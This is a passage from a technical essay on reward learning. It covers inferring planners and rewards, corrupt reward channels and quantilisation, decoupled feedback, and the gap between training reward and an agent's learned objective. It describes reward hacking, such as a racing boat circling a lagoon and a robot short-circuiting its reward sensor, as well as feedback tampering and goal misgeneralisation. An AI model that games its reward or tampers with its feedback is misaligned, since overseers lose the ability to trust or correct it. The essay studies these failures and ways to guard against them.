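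Known rewards helped most with demonstrators that were far from optimal. For the noisy version of the naive demonstrator, Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% and Algorithm 2 scored 75.8%. For the overconfident demonstrator without noise, Algorithm 2 scored higher, 86.7% against 82.1%. Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 2 benefits because most of their demonstrators were close to optimal. The three-point gap between the two averages is therefore weak evidence of how the assumptions would compare on real people.

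The version with neither assumption predicted the actions of all twelve demonstrators better than any other method, but the reward it inferred for the optimal demonstrator was almost worthless. This was possible because training measured only whether the planner and reward together reproduced the policy, and both were free to change. For example, if the reward map marks attractive squares with negative numbers and the network heads for negative numbers, the two errors cancel and the predictions are correct. But the reward test gives the map to a different planner, which treats higher numbers as better and heads the wrong way. More complicated encodings would work just as well, since nothing in the training requires higher numbers to mark more attractive squares. This freedom probably also improves the predictions, because the network doesn't have to stay near an optimal planner or fit any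 known rewards.

Oddly, the reported score for this version is 2.6%, with the same margin of error, for all twelve demonstrators. The conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, because a variant that alternated between adjusting the network and adjusting the rewards, also from a random start, averaged −3.9%, with scores that differed between demonstrators.

The exact planner shows the opposite pattern. For the optimal demonstrator, it recovered nearly all of the reward but predicted only about a quarter of the actions. Random guessing among the five actions would get about a fifth right. Many states have several equally good actions, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method. Still, someone who chose among these six methods by their predictions would have picked the one that did worst at recovering the reward. The exact planner's score also depended heavily on whether the planner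 matched the demonstrator, and it fell to 8.7% when the demonstrator was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. Learning the planner beat assuming the wrong one, but the gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Later work suggests that this loss came more from their method than from the idea. Schwarzer and colleagues used the same kind of grids to train a network to predict a reward map directly from a policy, with 5,000 examples with known rewards for training and another 2,000 to decide when to stop. For every type of demonstrator, the network came close to the maximum and did at least as well as Algorithm 1.

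The robot-arm experiments show how much knowing the rewards can help. In one, each demonstration traced a circle around the mirror image of the true goal. An observer who assumed the demonstrator was rational would conclude that it wanted to be at the mirrored position, and three standard imitation methods left the arm no closer to the goal than it started. The network was trained on such demonstrations paired with their rewards, so it could undo the mirroring. The resulting policy scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the true reward.

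This works only if the behaviour in the new task comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in training, which is a statistical version of Assumption 1. If the demonstrator stopped mirroring its goals, the network would send the arm to the wrong side, and nothing in the demonstration would reveal the mistake. Shah and colleagues consider Assumption 1 strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

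### Inferring rationality and reward together

Often there are no tasks with known rewards. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 estimate an agent's rationality and reward together, and each must replace the known rewards with another assumption.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, infer a reward from several experts who compare pairs of robot movements. Each expert has a trust value t, and the probability that the expert prefers movement i to movement j is

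1 / (1 + exp(−t(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))).

An expert with a positive t tends to follow the reward, one with a t of zero guesses, and one with a negative t consistently prefers the worse movement. The formula depends only on the product of t and the difference in reward, so reversing the signs of the reward and of every expert's trust doesn't change its result. This is the same reversal that turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the experts' comparisons overlap enough and the scale for trust is fixed, the only remaining ambiguities are this reversal and a harmless constant added to the reward.

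Their method deals with the reversal by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every expert, so that the majority determines the first steps of learning. It found the right sign in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, but never with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. The sign therefore depends on the assumption that most experts are reliable, which the comparisons cannot confirm.

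The ambiguity between the size of a reward and the reliability of the agent is easier to handle. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) removes it in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, by assuming that the overall size of the reward parameters is known. The behaviour then determines both the reward and the players' randomness, as long as the players don't choose completely at random and the game varies enough to tell the reward parameters apart. If the assumed size is five times too small, so is the estimated randomness, but the relative importance of the different rewards is still right. The question of sign doesn't arise, because the model doesn't allow a player to prefer worse outcomes.

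Other papers rely on knowledge of the circumstances. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks a person for new demonstrations that focus on particular features of the task. The paper assumes that the person's reward stays the same while their rationality about those features increases. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a model of the environment and a simulated user's behaviour to infer how limited the user's memory is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training on human feedback, weakens the assumption that people are equally rational throughout. It treats bias as a property of each response, since a person may show a bias in one answer and avoid it in another.

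*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) comes closest to a developer's situation, because the observed agent is still learning its reward. The method assumes that the agent's estimates converge to the true reward over time, but a developer who could assume this about a trained agent would already know what the agent pursues.

### The reward received and the reward pursued

All of these uses of a known reward require that it be the reward the agent pursues. This was true in the experiments of Shah and colleagues and of Schwarzer and colleagues because the researchers programmed the demonstrators and chose their goals.

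The reward is much harder to know when the subjects are people. Chan and colleagues consider asking volunteers for examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The experimenters would need a way to find out those rewards, and if they were wrong about how biases affect people's behaviour or reports, they couldn't detect the mistake from the data. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly for this reason. Paying people for their performance doesn't solve the problem either, because they may want more than the payment. For example, someone who earns a dollar for each correct answer may also want to go home early.

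Rawat and Rust point out that an economist who fixes the wrong reward for one action in each state can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but then mispredict what people would do if circumstances changed. When a study takes the whole reward as known, a mistake about it is likely to lead to a mistake about the planner. For example, if tennis players also try to save energy for later games, a study that assumes they care only about winning the current one may attribute false beliefs to them.

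The developer of a trained agent knows the training reward, but this may differ from both the reward the agent pursues and the intended reward. Suppose a developer trains the three-cell robot with R_coin and finds that it steps right regardless of where the coin is. If the robot pursues coins, its vision is faulty, and a better camera should fix the problem. If it has learned to pursue the right-hand end of the corridor instead, its vision is not at fault, and a better camera will not stop it from walking away from a coin on its left.

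## When the reward received differs from the reward intended

A developer can know exactly which rewards a learner received and still have trained it on the wrong ones. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat racing game, and it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues cite this case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) and also imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward. Both learners receive reward values directly, without having to infer them from anyone's behaviour, but those values are a poor guide to what their developers wanted.

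### Corrupt reward decision processes

Everitt and colleagues model such cases by adding two things to a Markov decision process. The *true reward* R(s) is the reward the developer intended for state s. The *corruption function* C takes a state and its true reward and returns the value that the agent receives, called the *observed reward*:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They depend only on the state, which loses no generality because a state can include the last action. C returns the true reward unchanged wherever the sensor works, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

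Because C is fixed, a second visit to the shower gives the same false 1 as the first. Errors that occur at random are much less harmful. In Maity and Mitra (2025), *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, an adversary may replace the reward at each step with any value, but only with a fixed probability ε below one half. Most visits to a state still give uncorrupted rewards, so the learner can collect many rewards and discard the extremes. This leaves an error of order √ε, which Maity and Mitra prove no method can avoid. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same contrast in language model training, where random grading errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it.

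Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy collects over t steps than the best policy for its environment. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class, and a policy's *worst-case regret* is its largest regret in any environment in that class. A policy may depend on the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards, so every learning algorithm counts as a policy, as does every fixed rule.

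### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt reward

Suppose the class includes every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards restricted to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 11 that any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof starts with any environment μ in the class, with true reward R and corruption function C. A second environment, μ′, has the same states and transitions, but with the true reward flipped and the corruption function adjusted to match:

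R′(s) = 1 − R(s)

C′(s, r) = C(s, 1 − r).

The second environment is also in the class, because the class includes all such functions and the even spacing makes 1 − r an allowed value. The two flips cancel in the observed reward:

C′(s, R′(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)).

An agent therefore has the same experiences in both environments, with the same probabilities, and acts the same way. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so if it expects a total of G in μ over t steps, it expects t − G in μ′.

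Let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any policy can expect to collect in μ. The most that any policy can expect in μ′ is t − m, which goes to the policy that does worst in μ. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in μ, and in μ′ it is

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the largest regret any policy can have in μ, choosing the μ that maximizes M − m completes the proof.

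For example, the robot is again in the middle of the three-cell corridor, with one move. The observed reward is 0 in the left-hand cell and 1 in the right-hand cell. Either both values match the true rewards or both are inverted. Stepping right has a regret of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and stepping left has the reverse. A robot that picks a direction by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of 1/2 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

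A robot that received no reward values could also toss a coin and guarantee the same 1/2. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define a general measure for this comparison in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They take all the reward functions that fit the feedback, find the choice whose worst loss over that set is smallest, and call that worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. If any corruption is possible, reward values are as uninformative for this robot as no feedback.

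The proof uses the same trick that negated a planner and a reward without changing the behaviour. In both cases something unknown stands between the reward and the data (the planner for the observer, the corruption function for the learner), and reversing it together with the reward leaves the data unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann, who borrow their half-of-maximal bound from Everitt and colleagues, treat human behaviour as a corrupted version of an optimal policy and argue that not knowing which reward to maximise is equivalent to having a reward channel with arbitrary corruption.

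Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, since nothing connects the observed reward to the true one if every corruption function is possible. They take the theorem as a reason to state precisely how the two rewards are related.

### Treating reward as evidence

An agent might avoid the problem by treating the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, rather than as the quantity to maximise. It would then choose whatever it expects to have the highest true reward. If it concluded that the shower's reading was probably false, it would stay out of the shower.

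Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with an ordinary reward maximiser under generous conditions. At most q states are corrupt, and the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. High true rewards are also common. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more. They prove (Theorem 16) that when q is at least 2, both agents' average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n for some classes of environments that meet all these conditions, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt.

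Suppose ten rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of these readings are wrong. After visiting every room, the reward maximiser settles in the one that shows 1.0. So does the agent that treats rewards as evidence, if it considers high readings likely to be accurate. But the readings would be the same if the room showing 1.0 were really worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 were worth 1.0. In that case, both agents get 0.9 less per step than they would in the best room. With 100 rooms, readings from 0.01 to 1.00 and the same swap between highest and lowest, they get 0.99 less per step even though 98 of the readings are accurate.

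An agent suspicious of very high readings would choose a different room, but the proof works for any room it chooses. The proof requires only that the agent ends up with a single favourite, which is true for nearly all prior beliefs.

This is a worst-case result. An agent with accurate beliefs about how often such swaps happen would do as well as possible on average, and if swaps are rare it would usually do well. Everitt and colleagues reply that the corrupt states in their examples are exactly the ones the agent prefers, as with the lagoon and the shower, so an average over random placements of corruption would be too optimistic.

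"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proposes a partial remedy that needs no extra data, called *quantilisation*. The agent explores, then picks a random state from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. With 2 corrupt states out of 100 and the best threshold, its average regret is at most about 0.26 per step.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9 each. With four goal tiles, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009 after a million steps. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that commits to one tile. With a single goal tile, the same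 agent's true reward was only 0.049, far below the 0.45 expected from choosing evenly between the goal and corrupt tiles. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.378. Quantilisation therefore depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, and on a suitable threshold.

### Feedback about a state from other states

Everitt and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. The shower's faulty sensor is the only source of information about the shower, so the agent never receives evidence that the sensor is wrong.

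With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in state s receives a reward value for a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. The value is blank if s′ is not observable from s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the value is blank for every state except the current one.

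Their Example 18 shows the difference with two states, here a kitchen and a shower. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. A corrupt room gives false values to an agent standing in it. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. A learner with decoupled feedback observes both rewards from each room, and always sees 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. The table lists which rooms would have to be corrupt for each possible true reward.

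| True reward (kitchen, shower) | Corrupt rooms, ordinary feedback | Corrupt rooms, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | shower | both |
| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 1, 0 | both | both |
| 1, 1 | kitchen | both |

The ordinary learner can rule out only the third row, so it can't determine whether the shower is worth anything. The learner with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the second.

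Theorem 19 generalises this. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other, at most q states are corrupt, and each state's reward is observable either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. Then some policy learns the entire true reward function in a finite expected number of steps. An observation from a safe state gives the true reward directly. Otherwise, at most q of the more than 2q observations are wrong, and the correct ones all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

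The two-room example doesn't meet this condition, because 2q is 2 and there are only two rooms. The agent succeeded because the two observations happened to agree. If they had disagreed, either room could have been the corrupt one, and the agent would have needed a third room to observe from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so the condition holds only if there is no corruption.

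Everitt and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, the average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence falls to zero (Theorem 20). The same agent could do almost as badly as possible under Theorem 16, so its failure there came from the data it received.

### Assumptions about the reward channel

The limit q and the list of safe states are assumptions about the reward channel, just as normative assumptions are assumptions about the planner. The agent cannot infer them from the reward values. Without them, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to decoupled feedback too, because the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way.

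Assumptions about a reward channel are often easier to justify than assumptions about a planner. A developer can build a sensor, test it and keep one laboratory where it is almost certain to work, but can't build a human mind. However, the assumption that at most q states are corrupt suits only errors that depend on where the agent is. A person who mistakes a tidy room for a clean one will give the robot the same wrong rating wherever it asks, so every state from which it can ask is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgement probably call for different assumptions.

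Everitt and colleagues reject the simpler assumption that every observed reward is within some small ε of the true one. Under that assumption, maximising the observed reward would lose at most 2ε of true reward per step, but all their examples violate it. The boat and the shower have high observed rewards and little or no true reward. Even small errors can make an improvement misleading, according to a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of available policies is rich enough, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

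The model can represent an agent hijacking its reward channel as a set of states in which the observed reward is far from the true one. But C stays fixed, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies decoupled feedback to agents that can tamper with their feedback. The agent asks its supervisor about an action that it samples separately from the one it takes. If it tampers with the feedback, the benefit goes to whichever action it asked about, so training does not favour tampering. This also assumes that tampering affects the answers to all questions equally.

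Recent theory replaces states with people or other sources of feedback, and the results again depend on the assumptions about those sources. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives comparisons from M sources over K episodes. They assume that each source's total deviation from ideal feedback is at most ω. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable regret is √(K/M) + ω. With 10,000 episodes, going from 4 sources to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10 and leaves the second unchanged, because adding sources averages out random disagreement but not any bias they share.

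*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) covers settings where most of the evaluators may be biased, so a majority vote can be wrong. If the evaluators' favourite action isn't the truly best one, a learner that gets steadily better at pleasing them loses a fixed amount of true reward at nearly every step. Its method occasionally checks the evaluators against easily verified facts, such as safety constraints, and reduces its trust in those who disagree with the facts. The influence of biased evaluators then shrinks exponentially, and the method recovers the right policy even when 80% of evaluators are adversarial. It assumes that truthful evaluators match the checks better than biased ones by some fixed margin. The checks serve the same purpose as a safe state in Theorem 19, which also makes a majority unnecessary.

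Feedback may also be missing altogether. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent cannot rule out, and hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of those functions, as when the agent never observes any reward. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a single reward that the agent can never observe removes the guarantee of finding an optimal policy. That paper's method assumes that such rewards have the lowest possible value, so the agent avoids anything whose reward it can't observe.

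An agent with enough information may still use it badly. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) turned the flip in Theorem 11 into a game for language models. One of two buttons pays a point, and a scorekeeper announces the result of each press. After round 4, the buttons may swap payouts or the scorekeeper may start announcing the opposite of every result, and either change produces the same announcements. Nik Khah then added an independent record of what one round actually paid. One record is enough to tell the two changes apart, but only because the rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round.

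Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, caught a lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. It answered all of those cases correctly when the prompt stated what had happened, so it hadn't misunderstood the question. Nik Khah made the models answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do if they could reason in writing first, or how newer models would do.

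### The intended reward and the learned objective

All of this concerns the gap between the reward the developer intended and the reward the learner received. There may be a second gap, between the reward received and what the trained agent pursues. If the boat circled the lagoon because it was pursuing its score, it shows only the first gap. The developers could find the mistake by watching the boat or rereading the scoring rule, and fix it by changing the rule.

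The theorems about corrupt reward exclude the second gap by definition. Everitt and colleagues define one of their agents as maximising expected observed reward and the other as maximising expected true reward, so the second agent pursues the true reward once it has learned what that is. A trained neural network is not defined as maximising any particular reward. Even if the three-cell robot received R_coin without error, its developer would not know whether it had learned to pursue coins or the right-hand end.

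## Why training leaves learned objective and competence mixed

Better reward records would not show the developer what the three-cell robot pursues, because training uses rewards to score what a policy does, and robots with different objectives can do the same things.

### The argument from training scores

The argument is a deduction from Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 and the definitions of a policy, a return and a compatible pair. It uses no experimental results.

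1. Training scores a policy only by the return it earns on the training distribution.
2. That return depends only on what the policy does in situations that occur in training.
3. All planner-reward pairs compatible with a policy produce the same actions, so they earn the same return.
4. Every reward function belongs to some pair that is compatible with the trained policy.
5. Therefore, the training score cannot favour one compatible pair over another, or rule out any reward function as the learned objective.

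Different policies can tie, just as different planner-reward pairs can. Bowling and colleagues discuss a world with two states and two policies that differ only in a state that neither reaches. No reward function can make one policy worth more than the other. So a developer who knows only the training score is uncertain about what the agent would do in new situations, as well as why it acts as it does. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof knew the whole policy and was uncertain only about why the agent acts as it does.

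The developer does know one decomposition. The training procedure, including the network's starting weights and any random choices, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it counts as a planner. Paired with the training reward, it yields the trained policy. This pair also predicts what policy training on a different reward would produce. But it describes how the policy came about, and the procedure stops running when training ends. It doesn't determine what the finished network pursues and how well it pursues it, which is the decomposition the developer wants. Natural selection and reproductive success form a similar pair. They explain why squirrels bury nuts, but a squirrel can bury nuts without pursuing reproductive success.

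### Three robots that go right

The five-cell corridor gives a concrete case. The arithmetic is easier if the cells have the numbers 0 to 4, the robot starts in cell 2 and the coin is worth 1. Training always places the coin in cell 4, the episode ends at the coin, and the discount rate is 0.9. Consider three robots:

- The *coin-seeker* plans as far ahead as necessary. Its reward is 1 for stepping onto the coin.
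- The *end-seeker* plans equally far ahead. Its reward is 1 for any step that ends in cell 4.
- The *one-step planner* considers only the next reward. Its reward is the coin reward plus potential shaping, with scores of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0 for cells 0 to 4.

The scores are the best returns available from each cell during training. From cell 3, the robot can collect the reward of 1 immediately. From cell 2 it needs one more step, which reduces the return to 0.9, and so on down to 0.729 from cell 0. Cell 4 scores 0 because the episode is over.

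This table shows the one-step planner's reward for each move, including the shaping. The last two columns show what happens if someone moves the coin to cell 0 and leaves the scores unchanged.

| Cell | Left, coin in 4 | Right, coin in 4 | Left, coin in 0 | Right, coin in 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0729 | 0 | episode over | episode over |
| 1 | −0.1539 | 0 | 0.8461 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.171 | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |
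| 3 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.19 | −1 |
| 4 | episode over | episode over | 0.9 | 0 |

With the coin in cell 4, going right is the better move in every cell. All three robots walk from cell 2 to cell 4 and earn a training return of 0.9.

With the coin in cell 0, the coin-seeker turns left and earns 0.9 again. The end-seeker walks to cell 4 and stays there, pushing against the wall. The one-step planner steps right from cell 2, because 0 is greater than −0.171. In cell 3 it steps back, because −0.19 is greater than −1. It then alternates between these two cells forever.

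The one-step planner is incompetent at collecting coins, since it never reaches a coin two steps away. Each move it makes is the best available for its own reward one step ahead, but over a longer period it does badly even by that reward. Going left twice would earn −0.171 + 0.9 × 0.8461, or about 0.59, whereas pacing forever adds up to −0.9. If the developer let it plan two steps ahead, it would go left and take the coin.

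The same improvement would not help the end-seeker, which already plans well. So the two failures need different fixes, although both robots had perfect training scores.

### One robot, two descriptions

The one-step planner's pacing after the coin was moved doesn't settle what its objective is, because the pacing fits two descriptions. In the first, the planner's five scores are part of the learned objective, which values some cells more than others. In the second, the objective values only coins, and the scores are part of the robot's competence, as estimates of how promising each cell is. These estimates were correct in training and became outdated when the coin was moved.

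Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved a general version of this. A planner that looks only H steps ahead ignores everything after that. A common remedy, which they trace to Claude Shannon's work of 1950, is a *leaf-evaluation heuristic*. The planner adds an estimate L of the value of the last state it considers, so that it maximises

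R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(H−1)R_H + γ^H L(s_H).

If the designer replaces the estimate with potential shaping of the reward, using L as the score, the total for any plan becomes the expression above minus L(s₀), where s₀ is the current state (Lemma 1). Preferences between plans therefore stay the same. In cell 2, with the coin in cell 0, the estimates give 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left. The shaped rewards are 0 for right and −0.171 for left, so the gap is 0.171 in both cases.

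The lemma holds for every H, so letting the robot plan further ahead would not show which description is right. Sorg and colleagues add that a constant difference guarantees identical behaviour from the three approximate planning methods they study, but not from every such method.

A similar equivalence holds during learning. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) cites Eric Wiewiora's proof that Q-learning on a shaped reward makes exactly the same updates as Q-learning on the original reward with different starting estimates. Suppose one robot learns from the shaped reward and starts with every estimate at 0, while another learns from the coin reward and starts with each cell's score as its estimate for both moves. Both have a step size of 0.5, and both step left from cell 2. The first robot lowers its estimate from 0 to −0.0855, and the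 second lowers its estimate from 0.9 to 0.8145. Both estimates drop by 0.0855, so the robots still rank the moves the same way. Someone watching either robot learn could not tell whether it had the shaped reward or had the coin reward and higher starting estimates.

Sorg and colleagues also prove that rewards can express more preferences than leaf evaluations can, so some unusual objectives are not equivalent to an estimate of this kind. If two routes start and end in the same places, a reward can favour one because of what happens along the way, but an estimate of the last state adds the same amount to both. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still guarantees that such a preference can be explained as some planner's mistake, but that planner may be much less natural than one with outdated estimates.

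### When another reward scores higher

The three robots earned the same reward in training. When agents have limited abilities, the result can be worse for the developer, because an agent that pursues something else may earn more of the developer's reward than an agent that pursues that reward.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, study this as a problem of design. They separate two jobs that a reward usually does at once: evaluating an agent and guiding it. A fitness function F evaluates the agent's whole life, and an internal reward function r guides its learning and planning. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the internal reward that leads to the highest expected fitness:

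r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r that the agent can use.

Here h is the history that results when the agent spends its life pursuing r, and the expectation is over all the environments it might face. One of the available rewards is the agent's fitness itself, so the best internal reward leads to at least as much expected fitness as the designer's own reward, and can lead to more.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms on a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees a worm only when it is in the same cell. It learns a model of what its actions do and plans with that model, but it has no memory of where it has looked. Fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

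Singh and colleagues searched over internal rewards with two parts. The first rewards eating. The second gives 1 − 1/c for an action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that cell, so actions the bird hasn't taken there recently get a larger reward. The table shows averages over 200 simulated environments.

| Internal reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
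|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| The designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird with the designer's reward usually ate about one worm and got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had found food before, although the next worm always appeared somewhere else. With the best reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically. Singh and colleagues point out that potential shaping could not have achieved this, because it would have kept the policy that was optimal according to the bird's faulty model, and that policy got the bird stuck.

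A developer who selected birds by how many worms they ate would therefore choose one whose reward gives novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating. But the weight on novelty can also count as competence, since the same bird could be described as wanting only worms and having a good rule for searching when it doesn't know where they are.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows the link between reward and ability even more clearly. The researchers ran the same task for longer and added a bird that remembered where it had looked. This bird ate 0.1153 worms per step, compared with 0.0745 for the bird that lacked this memory but had the best novelty bonus. The bonus therefore partly made up for the missing memory.

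In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A good internal reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. The benefit disappeared at a depth of eight steps, which is enough to reach a worm from anywhere on the grid, because the designer's reward already produced optimal behaviour at that depth. So this reason for the learned objective to differ from the training reward may weaken as agents become more capable. The ties between rewards would remain, since the result doesn't rule out another reward doing equally well.

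These experiments searched for a reward to put into an agent with a known planner, which is not how most networks learn. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by the same three researchers, introduced a method closer to ordinary training, called *policy gradient for reward design*. The agent plans with an internal reward, and a standard learning method adjusts that reward's parameters using the designer's reward. The agent receives the designer's reward throughout training and can still end up pursuing a different one. Its designers built in the internal reward, so the method doesn't show that an ordinary network develops one by itself.

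### Whether the learning algorithm breaks the tie

Training produces one network, even when many would score equally well. Which one it produces depends in large part on the algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some of these solutions rather than others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) says that training selects goals based on both low training loss and biases that favour, for example, simple goals.

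Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights directly, show where this bias enters. In the form that Gupta and colleagues give, the weights change after each episode by the sum, over all steps, of

ψ(s, a) × (discounted reward from that step onwards).

Here ψ(s, a) is the direction in which to change the weights so that action a becomes more likely in state s. The reward only determines the multiplier applied to this direction. The direction depends on how the network computes its actions, so two networks with the same policy can change in different ways and then respond differently in new situations. But once a network acts optimally throughout training, all the actions it takes in a given situation have equal expected returns, so the changes cancel on average. If the three corridor robots were networks of this kind, further training in the same corridor would not systematically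 push any of them towards a different objective.

Inductive bias is a serious reply because it can lead a model to learn the objective the developer intended. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English but that also followed them in French. They suggest that a less restricted goal, such as "follow instructions", may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English".

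However, a preference for simplicity doesn't always favour the intended goal. In the corridor, the end-seeker's objective may be easier to learn because it doesn't require recognising coins. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn goals that correlate consistently with reward, and both "coin" and "cell 4" correlate perfectly with reward in this training.

A more varied training distribution would break that correlation. If the coin is in cell 0 in half of the episodes, the coin-seeker still averages 0.9, while the other two average 0.45. Training would then favour the coin-seeker or change the other two. But a one-step planner with a second set of scores for the new position (0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729) would also average 0.9. Adding situations to training rules out only the objectives that would lead to worse behaviour in those situations.

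In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris also start from actions. They estimate how strongly training selects a "cognitive pattern" by working out which actions it would choose, and then how much those actions contribute to its influence after training. Patterns that choose the same actions therefore receive the same selection pressure. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

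A reader commenting on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay makes the fair objection that we can't infer probabilities from the number of possible objectives without an account of which objectives neural networks tend to learn. This also applies to the argument from training scores, which shows that many objectives are compatible with the score but not that they are equally likely. A developer who understood the algorithm's bias well could rule out many of them. The developer would have to learn about that bias by studying how networks generalise, since the reward values don't contain this information.

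### Agents with a separate reward model

Another reply is to build the agent so that its objective and competence are in separate parts. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with PlaNet, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018. PlaNet learns one model that estimates the current state from its observations, one that predicts the next state after an action, and one that predicts the reward in a given state. To act, it generates many action sequences, predicts the states each would lead to, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals.

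The argument's first premise doesn't hold for such an agent, because training also scores how well the reward model predicts rewards. Before deployment, the developer could check what reward an end-seeker's reward model predicts for cell 4 without a coin in it. A prediction of 1 would expose the problem, which the return alone doesn't reveal.

Separating the learned objective from competence also matters when repairing an agent. Ngo and colleagues point out that a better model of how actions change the world would probably make an agent more competent in new situations. But if its reward model is biased, the same improvement could make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. For example, an end-seeker with slippery wheels would reach the wrong end of the corridor more reliably if it could predict its own skids.

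An explicit reward model still leaves some uncertainty. If the coin was always in cell 4 during training, "1 for the coin" and "1 for cell 4" fit the reward data equally well. But this is ordinary induction again, and a developer who knows the intended reward function can supply more examples. The rewards that Shah and colleagues inferred could have their signs reversed, but the reward model's can't, because its predictions have to match the rewards the agent received.

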